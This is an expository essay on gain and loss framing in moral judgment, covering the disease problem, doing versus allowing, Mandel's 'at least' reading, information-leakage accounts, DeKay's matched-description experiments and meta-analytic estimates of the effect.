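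Kamm uses the disease problem to separate the distinction between losses and forgone gains from the distinction between doing and allowing. The disease causes the deaths, so officials only allow them, whichever program they choose and however the programs are worded. Under the gain wording, the 400 people they don't save miss out on a rescue, which Kamm calls a denied gain. Under the loss wording, people count the same deaths as losses that officials fail to prevent.

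Ordinary cases involving money can fill all four combinations:

| | She loses $100 she had | She misses $100 she would have received |
|---|---|---|
| You bring it about | You steal it from her purse | You intercept a cheque on its way to her |
| You let it happen | You don't warn her about a thief | You don't tell her about a prize she could claim |

If intuitions about doing and allowing were really about losses and forgone gains, failing to warn a woman about a thief should seem worse than intercepting a cheque sent to her, because only the thief leaves her with less than she had. Most people would presumably think intercepting the cheque is worse. That judgment would be hard to explain only by whether people see each outcome as a loss or a forgone gain, unless they think of the cheque as already hers. If they do, the reference point depends on what belongs to her, which is a moral or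 legal question.

Kamm also asks for equalised cases, which are pairs that differ in only one distinction. Colombo agrees that they are very hard to construct. Dreisbach argues that the disease problem fails this test because it doesn't describe what the programs do. A reader of the "saved" version might imagine a proven vaccine with only 200 doses and an experimental one with plenty. That reader might reject the experimental vaccine because it would put at risk 200 people whom the proven one would certainly save. An experiment would have to show how many people read the problem this way.

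Kamm also claims that careful thought protects the distinction between doing and allowing from framing. She thinks people will stop switching their choice with the framing once they notice that every program only allows deaths. Colombo objects that Kamm is already assuming her own definition of harming someone, which is intruding on that person's body or possessions. If philosophers have to derive such definitions from intuitions about cases, they can't use them to decide which intuitions are sound.

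Colombo suggests that the wording changes which deaths people feel responsible for. "400 people will die" sounds like something the program causes, so people gamble to avoid causing it. "200 people will be saved" makes the other 400 deaths sound like a side effect of a rescue. This explanation fits the answers to the disease problem as well as prospect theory does. But Kahneman and Tversky found a similar reversal in 1979 with hypothetical money, so wording can reverse choices even when nobody is harmed. Colombo's explanation may still account for part of the effect in moral cases, but confirming it would require an experiment that asks people whether they thought they were causing the deaths.

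Van Roojen (1999), in *Reflective Moral Equilibrium and Psychological Theory*, objects to the way Horowitz moves from psychology to ethics. He argues that she misunderstands the role of higher-order reflection, in which people examine their own intuitive judgments. A woman who learns that she counts killing as a loss and failing to rescue as a forgone gain can ask whether that is a good reason to treat them differently. If she decides on reflection that it is, the psychological explanation accounts for how she reached the judgment but does not show that it was mistaken.

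A reference point may also mark something that matters morally. A man's life is already his, and killing him is wrong partly because it takes something he has a right to. The photocopying employee's $9 wage may be a weaker example. The baseline in Schelling's tax law is different, because nobody has a right to have the government write "reduction" instead of "surcharge".

Horowitz's best-supported premise is that people judge outcomes from a reference point. Her claim about the words "kill" and "fail to save" is plausible, but the disease problem doesn't test it. Losses may well weigh more than forgone gains, though apparently not enough to forbid killing one person to save five. Her weakest premise is that the reference point has no moral weight. This is true of Schelling's baselines, but she would need to show that it is also true of a person's life.

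Unlike the disease problem, the rescue cases also involve different acts, which helps Quinn. A person who judges driving over someone differently from failing to reach someone is not contradicting himself. Horowitz's argument is stronger against an intuition that changes when the same act is described in other words. She treated it as an empirical question how many philosophical thought experiments have such psychological explanations, and that question has to be answered case by case.

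### Losses to other people and losses to oneself

The fairness surveys show that people's judgments of an action also depend on whether the person acting has something to lose. Kahneman and colleagues asked about a company that cuts its workers' wages by 5 percent. 77 percent of respondents called the cut unfair when the company was making money, but only 32 percent did when it was losing money, even though the workers lost the same amount in both versions. Judgments about prices follow the same pattern. 82 percent objected to a hardware store raising the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm, but only 21 percent objected to a grocer adding 30 cents to the price of lettuce because the wholesale price had gone up by 30 cents.

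Respondents therefore let a firm pass on its own loss but not take advantage of a shortage. They are more divided when a firm's costs fall. If a factory saves $20 on each table and keeps the price unchanged, 53 percent find that acceptable. The customers have lost nothing, but nearly half still think the factory should share the saving.

Judgments of fairness also depend on who gets the money. In one story, a store finds a last Cabbage Patch doll, a toy then in great demand, and auctions it to customers the week before Christmas. This seemed unfair to 74 percent of respondents, but to only 21 percent when the proceeds went to UNICEF. The winning bidder might pay the same amount in either case, so people who gave extra weight to customers' losses and considered nothing else would judge both auctions equally unfair.

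These surveys measure blame, but Chou and Murnighan (2013), in *Life or Death Decisions*, studied whether people are more willing to help when an appeal describes a loss to others. They showed 182 undergraduates a flyer for a charity that helps people on low incomes. The loss version said that contributors could minimise the chance of a decrease in the charity's ability to get people out of unemployment. The gain version said they could maximise the chance of an increase in its ability to get them into new jobs. The students guessed how much a philanthropist who saw the flyer would give. The mean guess was $12,426 for the loss version and $7,019 for the gain version.

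These are expected donations, and no money changed hands. The guesses varied widely, with a standard deviation of almost $21,000 in the loss group, so a few large ones could have strongly affected the means. Chou and Murnighan used logarithms to reduce that effect and still found a significant difference. The students' own willingness to help changed less. After the loss flyer, 60.2 percent offered to prepare letters for John's job search, compared with 52.1 percent after the gain flyer (p = 0.07). Fewer than one in five of those who offered prepared any. The flyers also suggest different facts. A charity trying to prevent a decline may need money more urgently than one hoping to grow, so a donor could reasonably give it more without being loss averse.

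In a second study, Chou and Murnighan measured actual turnout at a blood drive. They emailed 3,534 students in 19 residence groups, asking some to help prevent a death (a loss) and others to help save a life (a gain). They report turnout of 1.31 percent after the loss emails, 0.78 percent after the gain emails and 0.80 percent after an email giving only the time and place. The difference between the loss and gain emails was significant by their test (p = 0.02).

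The published figures are hard to reconcile, however. Five sets of residences of roughly equal size each received a different version of the email, and two versions used loss wording. The percentages therefore imply about 19 donors after the loss emails, 11 after the gain emails and 35 in all, yet the paper reports a total of 119. Chance could easily explain a difference of 19 donors to 11. The emails also differed in substance, since the loss version was about helping patients avoid dying and the gain version was about helping them stay healthy.

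The threat of a personal loss can make people less honest. Grolleau, Kocher and Sutan (2016), in *Cheating and Loss Aversion*, paid people to solve number puzzles. Some earned money for each solution, while others started with the full sum and lost part of it for each puzzle left unsolved. When participants reported their own scores unchecked, they exaggerated far more in the loss version. Schindler and Pfattheicher (2017), in *The Frame of the Game*, also found more dishonesty under loss framing, using die rolls and coin tosses. Charness and colleagues (2019), in *Cheating, Incentives, and Money Manipulation*, found no such difference in a die-rolling task when participants received their earnings in a sealed envelope at the end.

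Loss aversion is a natural explanation for the difference where it does appear. But a cheat may also feel that money he already holds is his, and that keeping it is less dishonest than claiming money he never had.

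## When two descriptions say the same thing

Chou and Murnighan's two flyers suggested different facts about the charity, so a donor could react to them differently without being inconsistent. Some psychologists think the same is true of the disease problem. A person who chooses the sure program when told "200 people will be saved" and the gamble when told "400 people will die" is inconsistent only if both wordings describe the same programs.

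### "At least 200"

The sentence "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400. Most researchers subtract 200 from 600 and conclude that 400 die. Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, calls this "proof by arithmetic" and objects that it works only if readers take the numbers as exact. People often use a number as a minimum. A woman who says she has $20 for a taxi isn't lying if she has $25.

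If people read the disease problem this way, it makes sense to switch programs when the wording changes. Suppose a reader takes "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200 and guesses 250, and takes "400 people will die" to mean at least 400 and guesses 450. She then expects the sure program to save 250 people under the gain wording and 150 under the loss wording. The gamble leaves her less to guess about because each outcome accounts for all 600 people. It saves 200 on average under both wordings. To save the most lives, she should choose the sure program under the gain wording and the gamble under the loss wording.

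In an experiment published in 2014, Mandel gave participants a scenario about 600 people at risk in a war-torn region and asked how they read the number in the sure option. In one group, 64 percent read it as "at least", 30 percent as "exactly" and 6 percent as "at most". The framing effect appeared only among those who read it as "at least". Another group read a complete description, which gives both parts of the outcome, such as "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved". In this group, only 24 percent chose "at least", 59 percent chose "exactly", and the framing effect disappeared.

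But Mandel did not assign people to readings at random, and those who read numbers exactly may also be the ones who notice that the two versions match. Adding "exactly" to the sure option is a better test, because the experimenter decides who sees it. When Mandel tried this with the original disease problem, the framing gap fell from 32 points (58 percent against 26 percent choosing the sure option) to 16 points (59 against 43). Only about 38 people saw each version, and the drop was not statistically significant.

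In *Exactly*, Simmons and Nelson (2013) repeated the test with about 98 people per version and found a strong framing effect even with the word "exactly" added. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had been using "exactly" in a yearly classroom version. Among his 250 most recent students, 63 percent chose the sure option when given the gain wording, compared with 25 percent when given the loss wording. That 38-point gap is larger than the one Mandel found without the word. Unless readers ignore "exactly", the "at least" reading can't be the main cause of the effect.

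When Mandel told participants that only 200 doses of vaccine would be available, 71 percent read "200 people will be saved" as "at most 200", and 64 percent still read "400 people will die" as "at least 400". These readings agree, so the framing effect should vanish, and Jou and colleagues found in 1996 that it did when people were given this explanation. But McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, doubt that anyone reads a sure sum of money as a minimum, yet Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 problem about gaining or losing a sure 500 produced a large framing effect.

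Mandel also cites a study by Teigen and Nikolaisen in which people judged two financial forecasts, but the result as he reports it doesn't support him. Participants thought the forecaster whose figure was too high was more accurate than the one whose figure was too low. If people read forecasts as minimums, they should think the opposite, because "at least 250,000 will be saved" is false when the true amount is 200,000, while "at least 150,000" is true.

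### What a speaker's choice of words reveals

A listener can learn different things from two logically equivalent statements, because the speaker's choice between them can be informative. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) distinguish logical equivalence, where each description must be true whenever the other is, from information equivalence, where a listener can draw no inference relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them. Responding differently to two descriptions would be irrational only if they were information equivalent.

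The argument follows from Bayes' rule. Let C be some fact that matters to the listener, and let "A" and "B" be two logically equivalent statements. If speakers say "A" more often when C is true than when it is false, then:

- P(C | speaker says "A") > P(C | speaker says "B")

Suppose half of all treatments are better than average, and doctors quote a survival rate for 80 percent of the better treatments and 50 percent of the worse ones, and a mortality rate for the rest. A patient who hears "80 percent survive" should put the chance that the treatment is better than average at 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.5), or 62 percent. If she hears "20 percent die", the chance is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.5), or 29 percent. She would be right to prefer the treatment with the survival rate, even though 80 percent survival and 20 percent mortality are the same outcome.

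In *Framing effects and rationality*, Sher and McKenzie describe experiments showing that speakers do choose their words this way. In one, participants rolled a six-sided die and reported how often it came up black or white. When three of six rolls were black, 83 percent described the result in terms of black if the die had one black side, but only 36 percent did if it had five. Speakers tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than expected.

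Listeners pick up such signals too. McKenzie and colleagues describe an experiment by Leong and colleagues (2017) about a basketball player who "made 40% of shots" or "missed 60% of shots". Participants valued him more highly after the "made" wording. A second group estimated how well a typical player shoots, and their estimates were lower after the "made" wording. A third group read both percentages along with one of these estimates. They valued the player more highly if the estimate came from someone who had read "made", so the difference in estimates alone was enough to produce the effect.

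Listeners should pay less attention to a speaker who wants to mislead them. Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, tested this in six experiments with 1,211 participants. The framing effect consistently shrank when speaker and listener were competing instead of cooperating. Limiting the speaker's freedom to choose the wording reduced the effect only occasionally, though it should also have shrunk then, since a speaker with no choice of wording reveals nothing by it.

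This is good evidence about descriptions of a single option, but the disease problem asks people to choose between two. Sher and McKenzie gave participants a complete description of both programs, asked which they preferred, and then had them describe the programs to a committee. Of those who preferred the sure program, 81 percent described its result as lives saved, compared with 48 percent of those who preferred the gamble. A committee member who heard the sure program described as saving lives could therefore infer that the speaker was more likely to prefer it.

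However, the speakers mostly described the gamble as a chance that 600 people will be saved and a chance that 600 will die. The disease problem uses the same word for both programs, so it isn't clear why "saved" should recommend the sure program over the gamble. McKenzie and colleagues, who include both inventors of the leakage account, acknowledge that nobody has yet established the account for problems of this kind.

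### Adding and removing parts of the description

Researchers have also tried to explain the disease problem by changing which parts of the outcomes they mention. Under the gain wording, the sure option has a good part (200 saved) and a bad part (400 not saved). The gamble has a good part (a 1/3 chance that 600 are saved) and a bad part (a 2/3 chance that nobody is). The standard problem mentions both parts of the gamble but only one part of the sure option, the good part under gain wording and the bad part under loss wording. Four accounts make different predictions about how changing the parts mentioned affects people's choices.

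Prospect theory assigns a value of zero to an outcome in which nothing is gained or lost. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* that the words "2/3 chance that nobody will be saved" therefore add nothing to the value of the gamble, so removing them should make no difference. The theory doesn't cover how people value "400 people will not be saved", or what they infer about a part that the description leaves out.

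Fuzzy-trace theory, developed by Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd, assumes that people reduce numbers to a simple gist, such as "some" or "none". Under the gain wording, the sure option becomes "some people will be saved" and the gamble becomes "some will be saved or none will". People prefer saving some to saving none, so they choose the sure option. Under the loss wording, they prefer the possibility that none die to the certainty that some do, so they choose the gamble. If the description of the gamble omits the "none" outcome, this contrast is lost and the framing effect should disappear.

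In the **explicated valence account**, proposed by Tombu and Mandel, an option's appeal depends on whether its description mentions good things, bad things or both. In the standard problem, the gamble's description always mentions both, so the gamble looks worse than a sure option described only by lives saved and better than one described only by deaths. DeKay and Dou scored a description +1 if it mentions only the good part, −1 if it mentions only the bad part and 0 if it mentions both. Subtracting the sure option's score from the gamble's gives −1 under the standard gain wording and +1 under the standard loss wording. A higher number means a stronger preference for the gamble.

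**The lower-bounding hypothesis** applies the "at least" reading to both options. "At least 200 saved" makes an option look better than the exact number would, "at least 400 not saved" makes it look worse, and a complete description does neither. Scoring these readings +1, −1 and 0 gives the same predictions as the valence scores, so choices alone can't show which account is correct.

| Change to the standard problem | Prospect theory | Fuzzy-trace theory | Valence scores and lower-bounding |
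|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the zero part of the gamble (nobody saved, nobody dies) | Same effect | No effect | No effect |
| Keep only the zero part of the gamble | Not specified | Larger effect | Larger effect |
| Give only the other part of the sure option (400 not saved, 200 do not die) | Not specified | Reversed or no effect, depending on the version | Reversed effect |
| Give both parts of both options | Not specified | No effect | No effect |

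### DeKay's replication

DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, tested these predictions with 906 online participants and 521 students. Choices mostly followed the valence scores, but some framing effect remained even when both options were fully described, contrary to the predictions of every theory except prospect theory. However, only 97 participants chose between two fully described options, and the sure option always came first.

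In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,697 US adults. The sample resembled the adult population in gender, race, region and income, but had too few people without a college education. The description of each option could give its good part, its bad part or both, which made nine combinations under each wording and 18 in all. Each participant saw one of the 18, with the options in random order.

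Each participant made one choice in each of four domains. In each choice, the sure option and the gamble had the same expected value.

| Domain | At risk | Chance of the gamble's good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | 3,000 people | 2/5 |
| Drought | 24,000 acres of crops | 1/2 |
| Investment | $15,000 | 1/3 |
| Wildfire | 7,200 animals | 1/4 |

The next table gives the percentage of people who chose the gamble in the standard problem and under each of the four changes, with all four domains combined. The framing gap is therefore the loss percentage minus the gain percentage.

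| Descriptions | Chose gamble, gain wording | Chose gamble, loss wording | Framing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.8% | 47.5% | 23.7 points |
| Without the zero part of the gamble | 36.7% | 29.6% | −7.1 points |
| With only the zero part of the gamble | 11.3% | 82.3% | 71.0 points |
| With only the other part of the sure option | 35.2% | 25.5% | −9.7 points |
| Complete | 25.0% | 34.9% | 9.9 points |

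The standard effect was about half the size that Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1981, and slightly more than half of the choices were for the sure option even under the loss wording. The effect still depended heavily on what the descriptions mentioned. According to prospect theory, removing the zero part of the gamble should not have changed the effect, but the gap between the two wordings went from 24 points to −7. Keeping only the zero part tripled the original gap. In that version, the gain wording offers "200 people are saved" or "a 2/3 chance that no people are saved", and the loss wording offers "400 people die" or "a 1/3 chance that no people die", so it is not surprising that most people switch to the gamble under the loss wording.

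Complete descriptions reduced the gap from 23.7 points to 9.9, a reduction of about 58 percent. The reduction is about 55 percent when measured in the log odds of choosing the gamble. Both percentages are imprecise because only 118 people saw the standard version. The remaining effect is better supported, since it comes from 477 people, was statistically significant (p < 0.001), and appeared whichever option came first. It was significant in three of the four domains.

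The same pattern appears when the descriptions are incomplete but matched, meaning that both wordings mention the good or bad parts of the same options. In all nine matched pairs, including the complete one, more people chose the gamble under the loss wording. The difference ranged from 1.7 to 20.3 points and was significant in seven pairs. In DeKay's regression, the loss wording still roughly doubled the odds of choosing the gamble after accounting for the valence scores.

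Most earlier studies, including Anton Kühberger's in 1995 and Mandel's in 2014, had found no framing effect with complete descriptions. DeKay suggests that this may be due to differences in participants or scenarios, or to chance, because these studies typically had fewer than 100 people choosing between complete options. The small samples support chance as the explanation. With 50 people per wording and choices like those in DeKay's experiment, the standard error of the framing gap would be about 9 points, so researchers would usually miss a true gap of 10 points.

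### Why some of the effect remains

DeKay's explanation starts from an idea of Kühberger and Carmen Tanner, that "some people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no one will be saved". Complete descriptions of the sure option contain the milder kind of statement, and complete descriptions of the gamble contain the more extreme kind. Under the gain wording, for example, the reader sees these options:

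- **Sure option:** 200 people are saved and 400 people are not saved.
- **Gamble:** a 1/3 chance that 600 people are saved and a 2/3 chance that no people are saved.

The gamble's good and bad parts are equally strong, so they cancel. Under the gain wording, the sure option looks good overall because "400 people are not saved" is too weak to cancel "200 people are saved". Under the loss wording, it looks bad overall because "200 people do not die" is too weak to cancel "400 people die".

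To put numbers on this, DeKay rescaled the valence scores for the sure option with a factor f between 0 and 1. At f = 1, negations such as "400 people are not saved" count as much as the gamble's zero outcomes, and the scores are the same as before. A lower f makes negations milder. The scores for the sure option become:

- under gain wording: f × score + (1 − f)
- under loss wording: f × score − (1 − f)

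The value f = 0.61 fitted the choices best. With this value, a complete sure option scores +0.39 under the gain wording and −0.39 under the loss wording, instead of the original 0. The complete gamble still scores 0, so its advantage over the sure option is −0.39 under gain wording and +0.39 under loss wording, compared with −1 and +1 in the standard problem. The model therefore predicts that complete descriptions leave 39 percent of the standard effect, and in DeKay's data they left about 42 percent.

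With the rescaled scores in the regression, the separate effect of the wording was close to zero (a coefficient of −0.07, down from 0.77) and no longer significant. DeKay also compared the models by the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises poor fit and extra parameters, so lower scores are better. The rescaled model without a separate term for the wording scored 7,527, and its best rival, a version of fuzzy-trace theory, scored 7,581. Statisticians usually treat a difference of more than 10 as very strong evidence for the model with the lower score.

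Another rival was a version of the lower-bounding hypothesis that weights the two options differently. It fitted about as well as the rescaled model once DeKay added a separate term for the wording, but it can't explain why the wording still matters. It also weighted the gamble's description nearly twice as heavily as the sure option's, even though Mandel had found that people are less likely to read the numbers in the gamble as minimums than those in the sure option.

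DeKay did not preregister the rescaled model, and he chose f to fit the data, so the model's success is less impressive than if he had predicted the result. But the same value of f also removed the leftover effect in the two samples from 2024, which he had not used to estimate f. He hasn't shown that people find "400 people are not saved" milder than "no people are saved". Researchers could test this by asking people to rate the statements separately and checking whether those who see the largest difference show the largest framing effect.

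The "at least" reading may also contribute to the remaining effect. About a quarter of Mandel's participants still read the numbers in complete descriptions as minimums, down from nearly two thirds. If a similar share of DeKay's participants did so, they could account for some of the effect, although DeKay's version of the hypothesis assumes that complete descriptions are unambiguous.

Complete descriptions can still be worded as gains or losses. DeKay's gain versions say "saved" and "not saved", and his loss versions say "die" and "do not die". If these words still move some people's reference point, prospect theory could explain the remaining effect. A description such as "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die" would be the same in both versions, so it couldn't produce a framing effect.

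### Is the remaining effect irrational?

When the descriptions are complete, people can no longer defend a switch by saying they didn't know what would happen to the other 400. They might still infer something from the use of "saved" or "die", but nobody has shown that this inference would favour the sure option. Under expected utility theory, a person with a definite preference between the programs should choose the same one under both wordings.

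McKenzie and colleagues reply that many people have no definite preference. Someone may value a hat at between $10 and $20 without having an exact price in mind, and may be just as vague about whether guaranteeing 200 lives is better than taking a chance on saving all 600. This differs from indifference, because a person who was exactly indifferent between the programs would prefer one if it saved one extra life, while a person with no ranking might still be undecided. Either choice is then compatible with the undecided person's values, and it does no harm if the wording influences which one she makes. Even someone with complete preferences could choose either option if he cares only about the average number of lives saved, because the averages are equal.

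Psychologists have also asked people whether they regret switching. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1984 that people who notice their conflicting answers wish they were consistent, but McKenzie and colleagues point out that the 1984 paper gave no figures. In two experiments by Deborah Frisch in 1993, 69 percent and 47 percent of those who switched on the disease problem later said they should have treated both versions alike. In an experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, about 20 percent switched. On a scale from −3 (unreasonable) to 3 (reasonable), those who switched rated responding differently at 1.3 on average, and the others rated it at 0.1. Reading arguments for and against consistency hardly changed these ratings. This experiment's figures cover only the 53 percent of participants who passed a comprehension question, and people may be reluctant to call their own behaviour unreasonable.

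The case for calling the effect irrational is stronger when one person makes several choices. Suppose an official faces the same disease in two regions, with 600 people at risk in each. In the first region, her report uses the gain wording, and she chooses to save 190 people for certain over a 1/3 chance of saving all 600. In the second, her report uses the loss wording, and she chooses the same gamble over a program in which 390 people die for certain and 210 are saved. If she had gambled in the first region and chosen the sure program in the second, she would have faced the same gamble and saved 20 more people for certain.

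McKenzie and colleagues accept that inconsistent choices can combine badly, but they doubt that this happens often outside the laboratory. The official's mistake depends on the wording being strong enough to make her give up lives in both regions. DeKay's experiment shows that wording still affects choices when the descriptions are complete, but it doesn't show that anyone would accept a worse outcome because of the wording, since the options always had the same expected value and each participant saw only one wording. The remaining 10-point gap is a failure of consistency for people who have a definite preference, but it may be a harmless way of settling the choice for people whose values leave it open.

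## How much gain and loss wording moves people's moral judgments

DeKay's 24-point gap for the standard disease problem comes from a single experiment. In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total, to estimate how much gain and loss wording affects moral judgments in general. They looked for any moral scenario that researchers had described in both positive and negative terms, whether or not it involved a gamble.

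### The average effect

McDonald and colleagues expressed each result as Cohen's d, which is the difference between the average answers under the two wordings divided by the standard deviation of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. In experiments where each participant saw only one wording, the average d was 0.50, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.44 to 0.57.

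Multiplying d by π/√3, or about 1.81, gives the approximate difference between gain and loss wording in the log odds of choosing the safe option. A d of 0.50 becomes 0.91. If the two options are equally popular overall, about 61 percent of people choose the safe option under gain wording and 39 percent under loss wording, a framing gap of 22 points. The gap is smaller if most people prefer the same option under both wordings. The table applies this conversion to the other averages.

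| Effects included | Average d | Approximate framing gap |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments with one wording per person | 0.50 | 22 points |
| The same, corrected for unpublished studies | 0.22 | 10 points |
| Original disease problem | 0.55 | 24 points |
| All other scenarios | 0.46 | 21 points |
| Human lives at risk | 0.51 | 23 points |
| No human lives at risk | 0.43 | 19 points |

The original disease problem produces a larger effect than the other scenarios, but only by about 4 points (p = 0.018). The difference between scenarios with and without lives at risk is not significant (p = 0.15), but only 25 effect sizes came from scenarios without lives at risk, so a real difference could have gone unnoticed. Students and non-students gave similar results, as did online and laboratory experiments.

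The effects vary widely around these averages. McDonald and colleagues' estimate of the variance between studies implies that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.32. About 95 percent of them would then lie between −0.1 and 1.1, ranging from a slight effect in the opposite direction to a gap of more than 45 points.

The second row of the table gives the average corrected for publication bias. Journals are more likely to publish a small study if it finds a large effect, which inflates the average of the published results. McDonald and colleagues found the usual signs of this bias: few small studies reported weak effects, and many results were right at the border of statistical significance. They then used trim-and-fill, which adds imaginary studies with weaker results until the small studies spread evenly around the average. It added 93 studies, and the average fell from 0.50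 to 0.22.

Trim-and-fill assumes that the uneven spread comes from missing studies. If small studies found larger effects for some other reason, such as using scenarios where wording matters more, the correction lowers the average too much. The true average is probably between 0.22 and 0.50.

### Choices and verdicts

McDonald and colleagues set out to exclude studies in which participants only made a choice or stated a preference. But 85 percent of the effect sizes in their comparison of scenarios came from the disease problem, in which participants say which of two programs they would favor, or from variants of it. The disease problem itself supplied 116 of the 243 effect sizes, and versions with different numbers or a different catastrophe supplied another 91.

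Decisions about other people's lives can reasonably be called moral, and McDonald and colleagues explicitly include medical decisions made on someone else's behalf. But someone can prefer one program without thinking it would be wrong to adopt the other. The meta-analysis is therefore mostly evidence of how wording affects the choice between a certain rescue and a risky one, and much less of how it affects judgments of right and wrong.

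The effect may be weaker in the 36 effect sizes that don't come from the disease problem or its variants. Their mean d is about 0.28, or a gap of about 13 points, when calculated back from the published averages with every effect size weighted equally. This estimate is rough because the original analysis gave more weight to precise studies, and the estimate isn't corrected for publication bias.

### Saving five or killing one

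Wording can also change answers to dilemmas whose outcomes are certain. In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) asked people to resolve dilemmas in which one group or another would die. Half of the participants read versions worded in terms of killing, and half read versions with the same outcomes worded in terms of saving.

One of the dilemmas was the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading towards five workmen and someone can pull a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person. Demaree-Cotton (2014) reports in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* that people were more likely to agree with pulling the lever when it was described as saving the five than when it was described as killing the one. In both cases, participants knew that five people would live and one would die if the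 lever was pulled.

The reflection effect can't explain this result, because neither option is a gamble. Loss aversion doesn't explain it well either. Suppose the wording applies to both options, so that pulling the lever saves five people instead of one, or kills one instead of five. Prospect theory then favors pulling the lever under both wordings, because λ multiplies both the one death and the five deaths. If people instead respond only to the outcome the description mentions, pulling the lever looks like a gain of five lives in one version and a loss of one in the other. Even a person who weighs gains and losses equally (λ = 1) would approve of the first and disapprove of the second, so the change of verdict doesn't require loss aversion.

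A simpler explanation is that "killing" refers to something most people think is wrong. The word may also remind readers of a morally relevant fact, since many philosophers think harming is worse than not aiding. People who change their verdict for this reason are still inconsistent if they knew all along that the lever would kill someone, but the wording has affected them by reminding them of a moral consideration.

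In their meta-analysis, McDonald and colleagues treat this effect and the one in the disease problem as the same kind of result. They coded the option that saves more lives in trolley problems as equivalent to the safe option, because Petrinovich and O'Neill had found more support for it under the save wording. This coding puts the two effects in the same direction, but the average then combines people's attitudes to risk with their attitudes to causing a death.

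### Lives and money

Jiang, Marcowski and colleagues (2023), in *People conform to social norms when gambling with lives or money*, found that the switch from caution to gambling was smaller for lives than for money. It should have been larger if lives made people especially sensitive to losses, but the two experiments differ in more than what was at stake.

In the first experiment, 360 students made choices about pandas threatened by a disease. Some chose between saving 10 pandas for certain and a 50 percent chance of saving a number that varied from 10 to 30. Others chose between losing 10 for certain and a 50 percent chance of losing 10 to 30. In the second experiment, 283 students made the same choices about hypothetical dollars of their own.

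| At stake | Gambled for gains | Gambled with losses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 18% | 42% | 24 points |
| Dollars | 27% | 65% | 38 points |

This difference, which Jiang and colleagues call a framing effect, is closer to the reflection effect, because saving 10 pandas and losing 10 are different outcomes.

The difference was significantly larger for money (p = 0.034), but Jiang and colleagues consider this hard to interpret because students gambled so seldom with pandas that their answers had less room to change. Odds are less affected by that problem, and changing from gains to losses still multiplied the odds of gambling by more for dollars (about 5.0) than for pandas (about 3.3). However, one experiment involved an endangered species and the other the students' own money, so the results can't isolate the effect of lives being at stake.

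Most choices about pandas were cautious even when the students faced losses. Jiang and colleagues suggest that people may fear wiping out a rare species, or may think it wrong to gamble with lives at all. The second explanation doesn't fit the original disease problem, where most students gambled with human lives under the loss wording.

The same experiment shows that other influences can be just as strong. When some of the students facing panda losses learned that their peers usually avoided the gamble, their rate of gambling fell from 46 to 19 percent. That 27-point drop is slightly larger than the difference between gains and losses.

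### Do training and reflection help?

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested whether expertise in philosophy makes people's moral judgments less sensitive to gain and loss wording. They compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, almost all of them PhDs, with 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant read about a disease expected to kill 800 people and a nuclear meltdown expected to kill 600, with one scenario worded in terms of people saved and the other in terms of people who would die.

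In the first scenario they read, 32 percent of the philosophers chose the gamble under the "saved" wording and 79 percent under the "die" wording, a gap of 47 points. Among the other academics, the figures were 43 and 83 percent, a gap of 40 points. Chance could easily explain the difference between the two gaps.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent a median of 77 seconds on the first scenario, compared with 45 for the rest, but wording affected them just as much. The effect was also no smaller among the 62 percent of philosophers who said they were familiar with framing effects, or the 13 percent who claimed expertise in them. The group claiming expertise was small, so the experiment might not have detected a moderate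 benefit of expertise. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 2014 study in which intelligence analysts showed larger framing effects on the disease problem than students did.

After participants had answered a scenario with the opposite wording, their choices in the second scenario moved closer to an even split, as if their first answer still influenced them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman take this as evidence against Mandel's view that readers treat the numbers as minimums, because each version was worded the same whether it came first or second. But people who read the numbers as minimums might also want their second answer to agree with their first.

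In a 2025 post on the Experimental Philosophy Blog, the philosopher and psychologist Joshua Knobe suggests why reflection might not help. He thinks the sure program seems right under one wording and the gamble under the other, and that both intuitions are stable. A person can have both while being certain that the wording shouldn't matter, just as a visual illusion persists after the viewer learns that it is one. This would explain why experts are affected too. It fits less well with the second scenarios, where people's answers did shift, unless they were deliberately trying to be consistent.

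The experiment's gaps correspond to a d of more than 1, and nearly 1,400 people answered its first scenario, whereas publication bias tends to inflate small studies. The corrected average of 0.22 is therefore probably too low for the disease problem and its close variants, even if it is about right for other moral scenarios.

### How many people switch?

We can't tell from a gap between two groups how many individuals would change their answer if the wording changed. Suppose 60 of 100 people choose the sure option under gain wording, and 40 of another 100 choose it under loss wording. Either population below would produce those figures.

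| | Always choose sure option | Always gamble | Sure option only under gain wording | Sure option only under loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population A | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Population B | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 |

A 20-point gap between the gain and loss wordings means that at least 20% of people change their answer with the wording. The true share could be larger. For example, the gap would also be 20 points if 60% of people changed their answer, 40% in the expected direction and 20% in the opposite direction.

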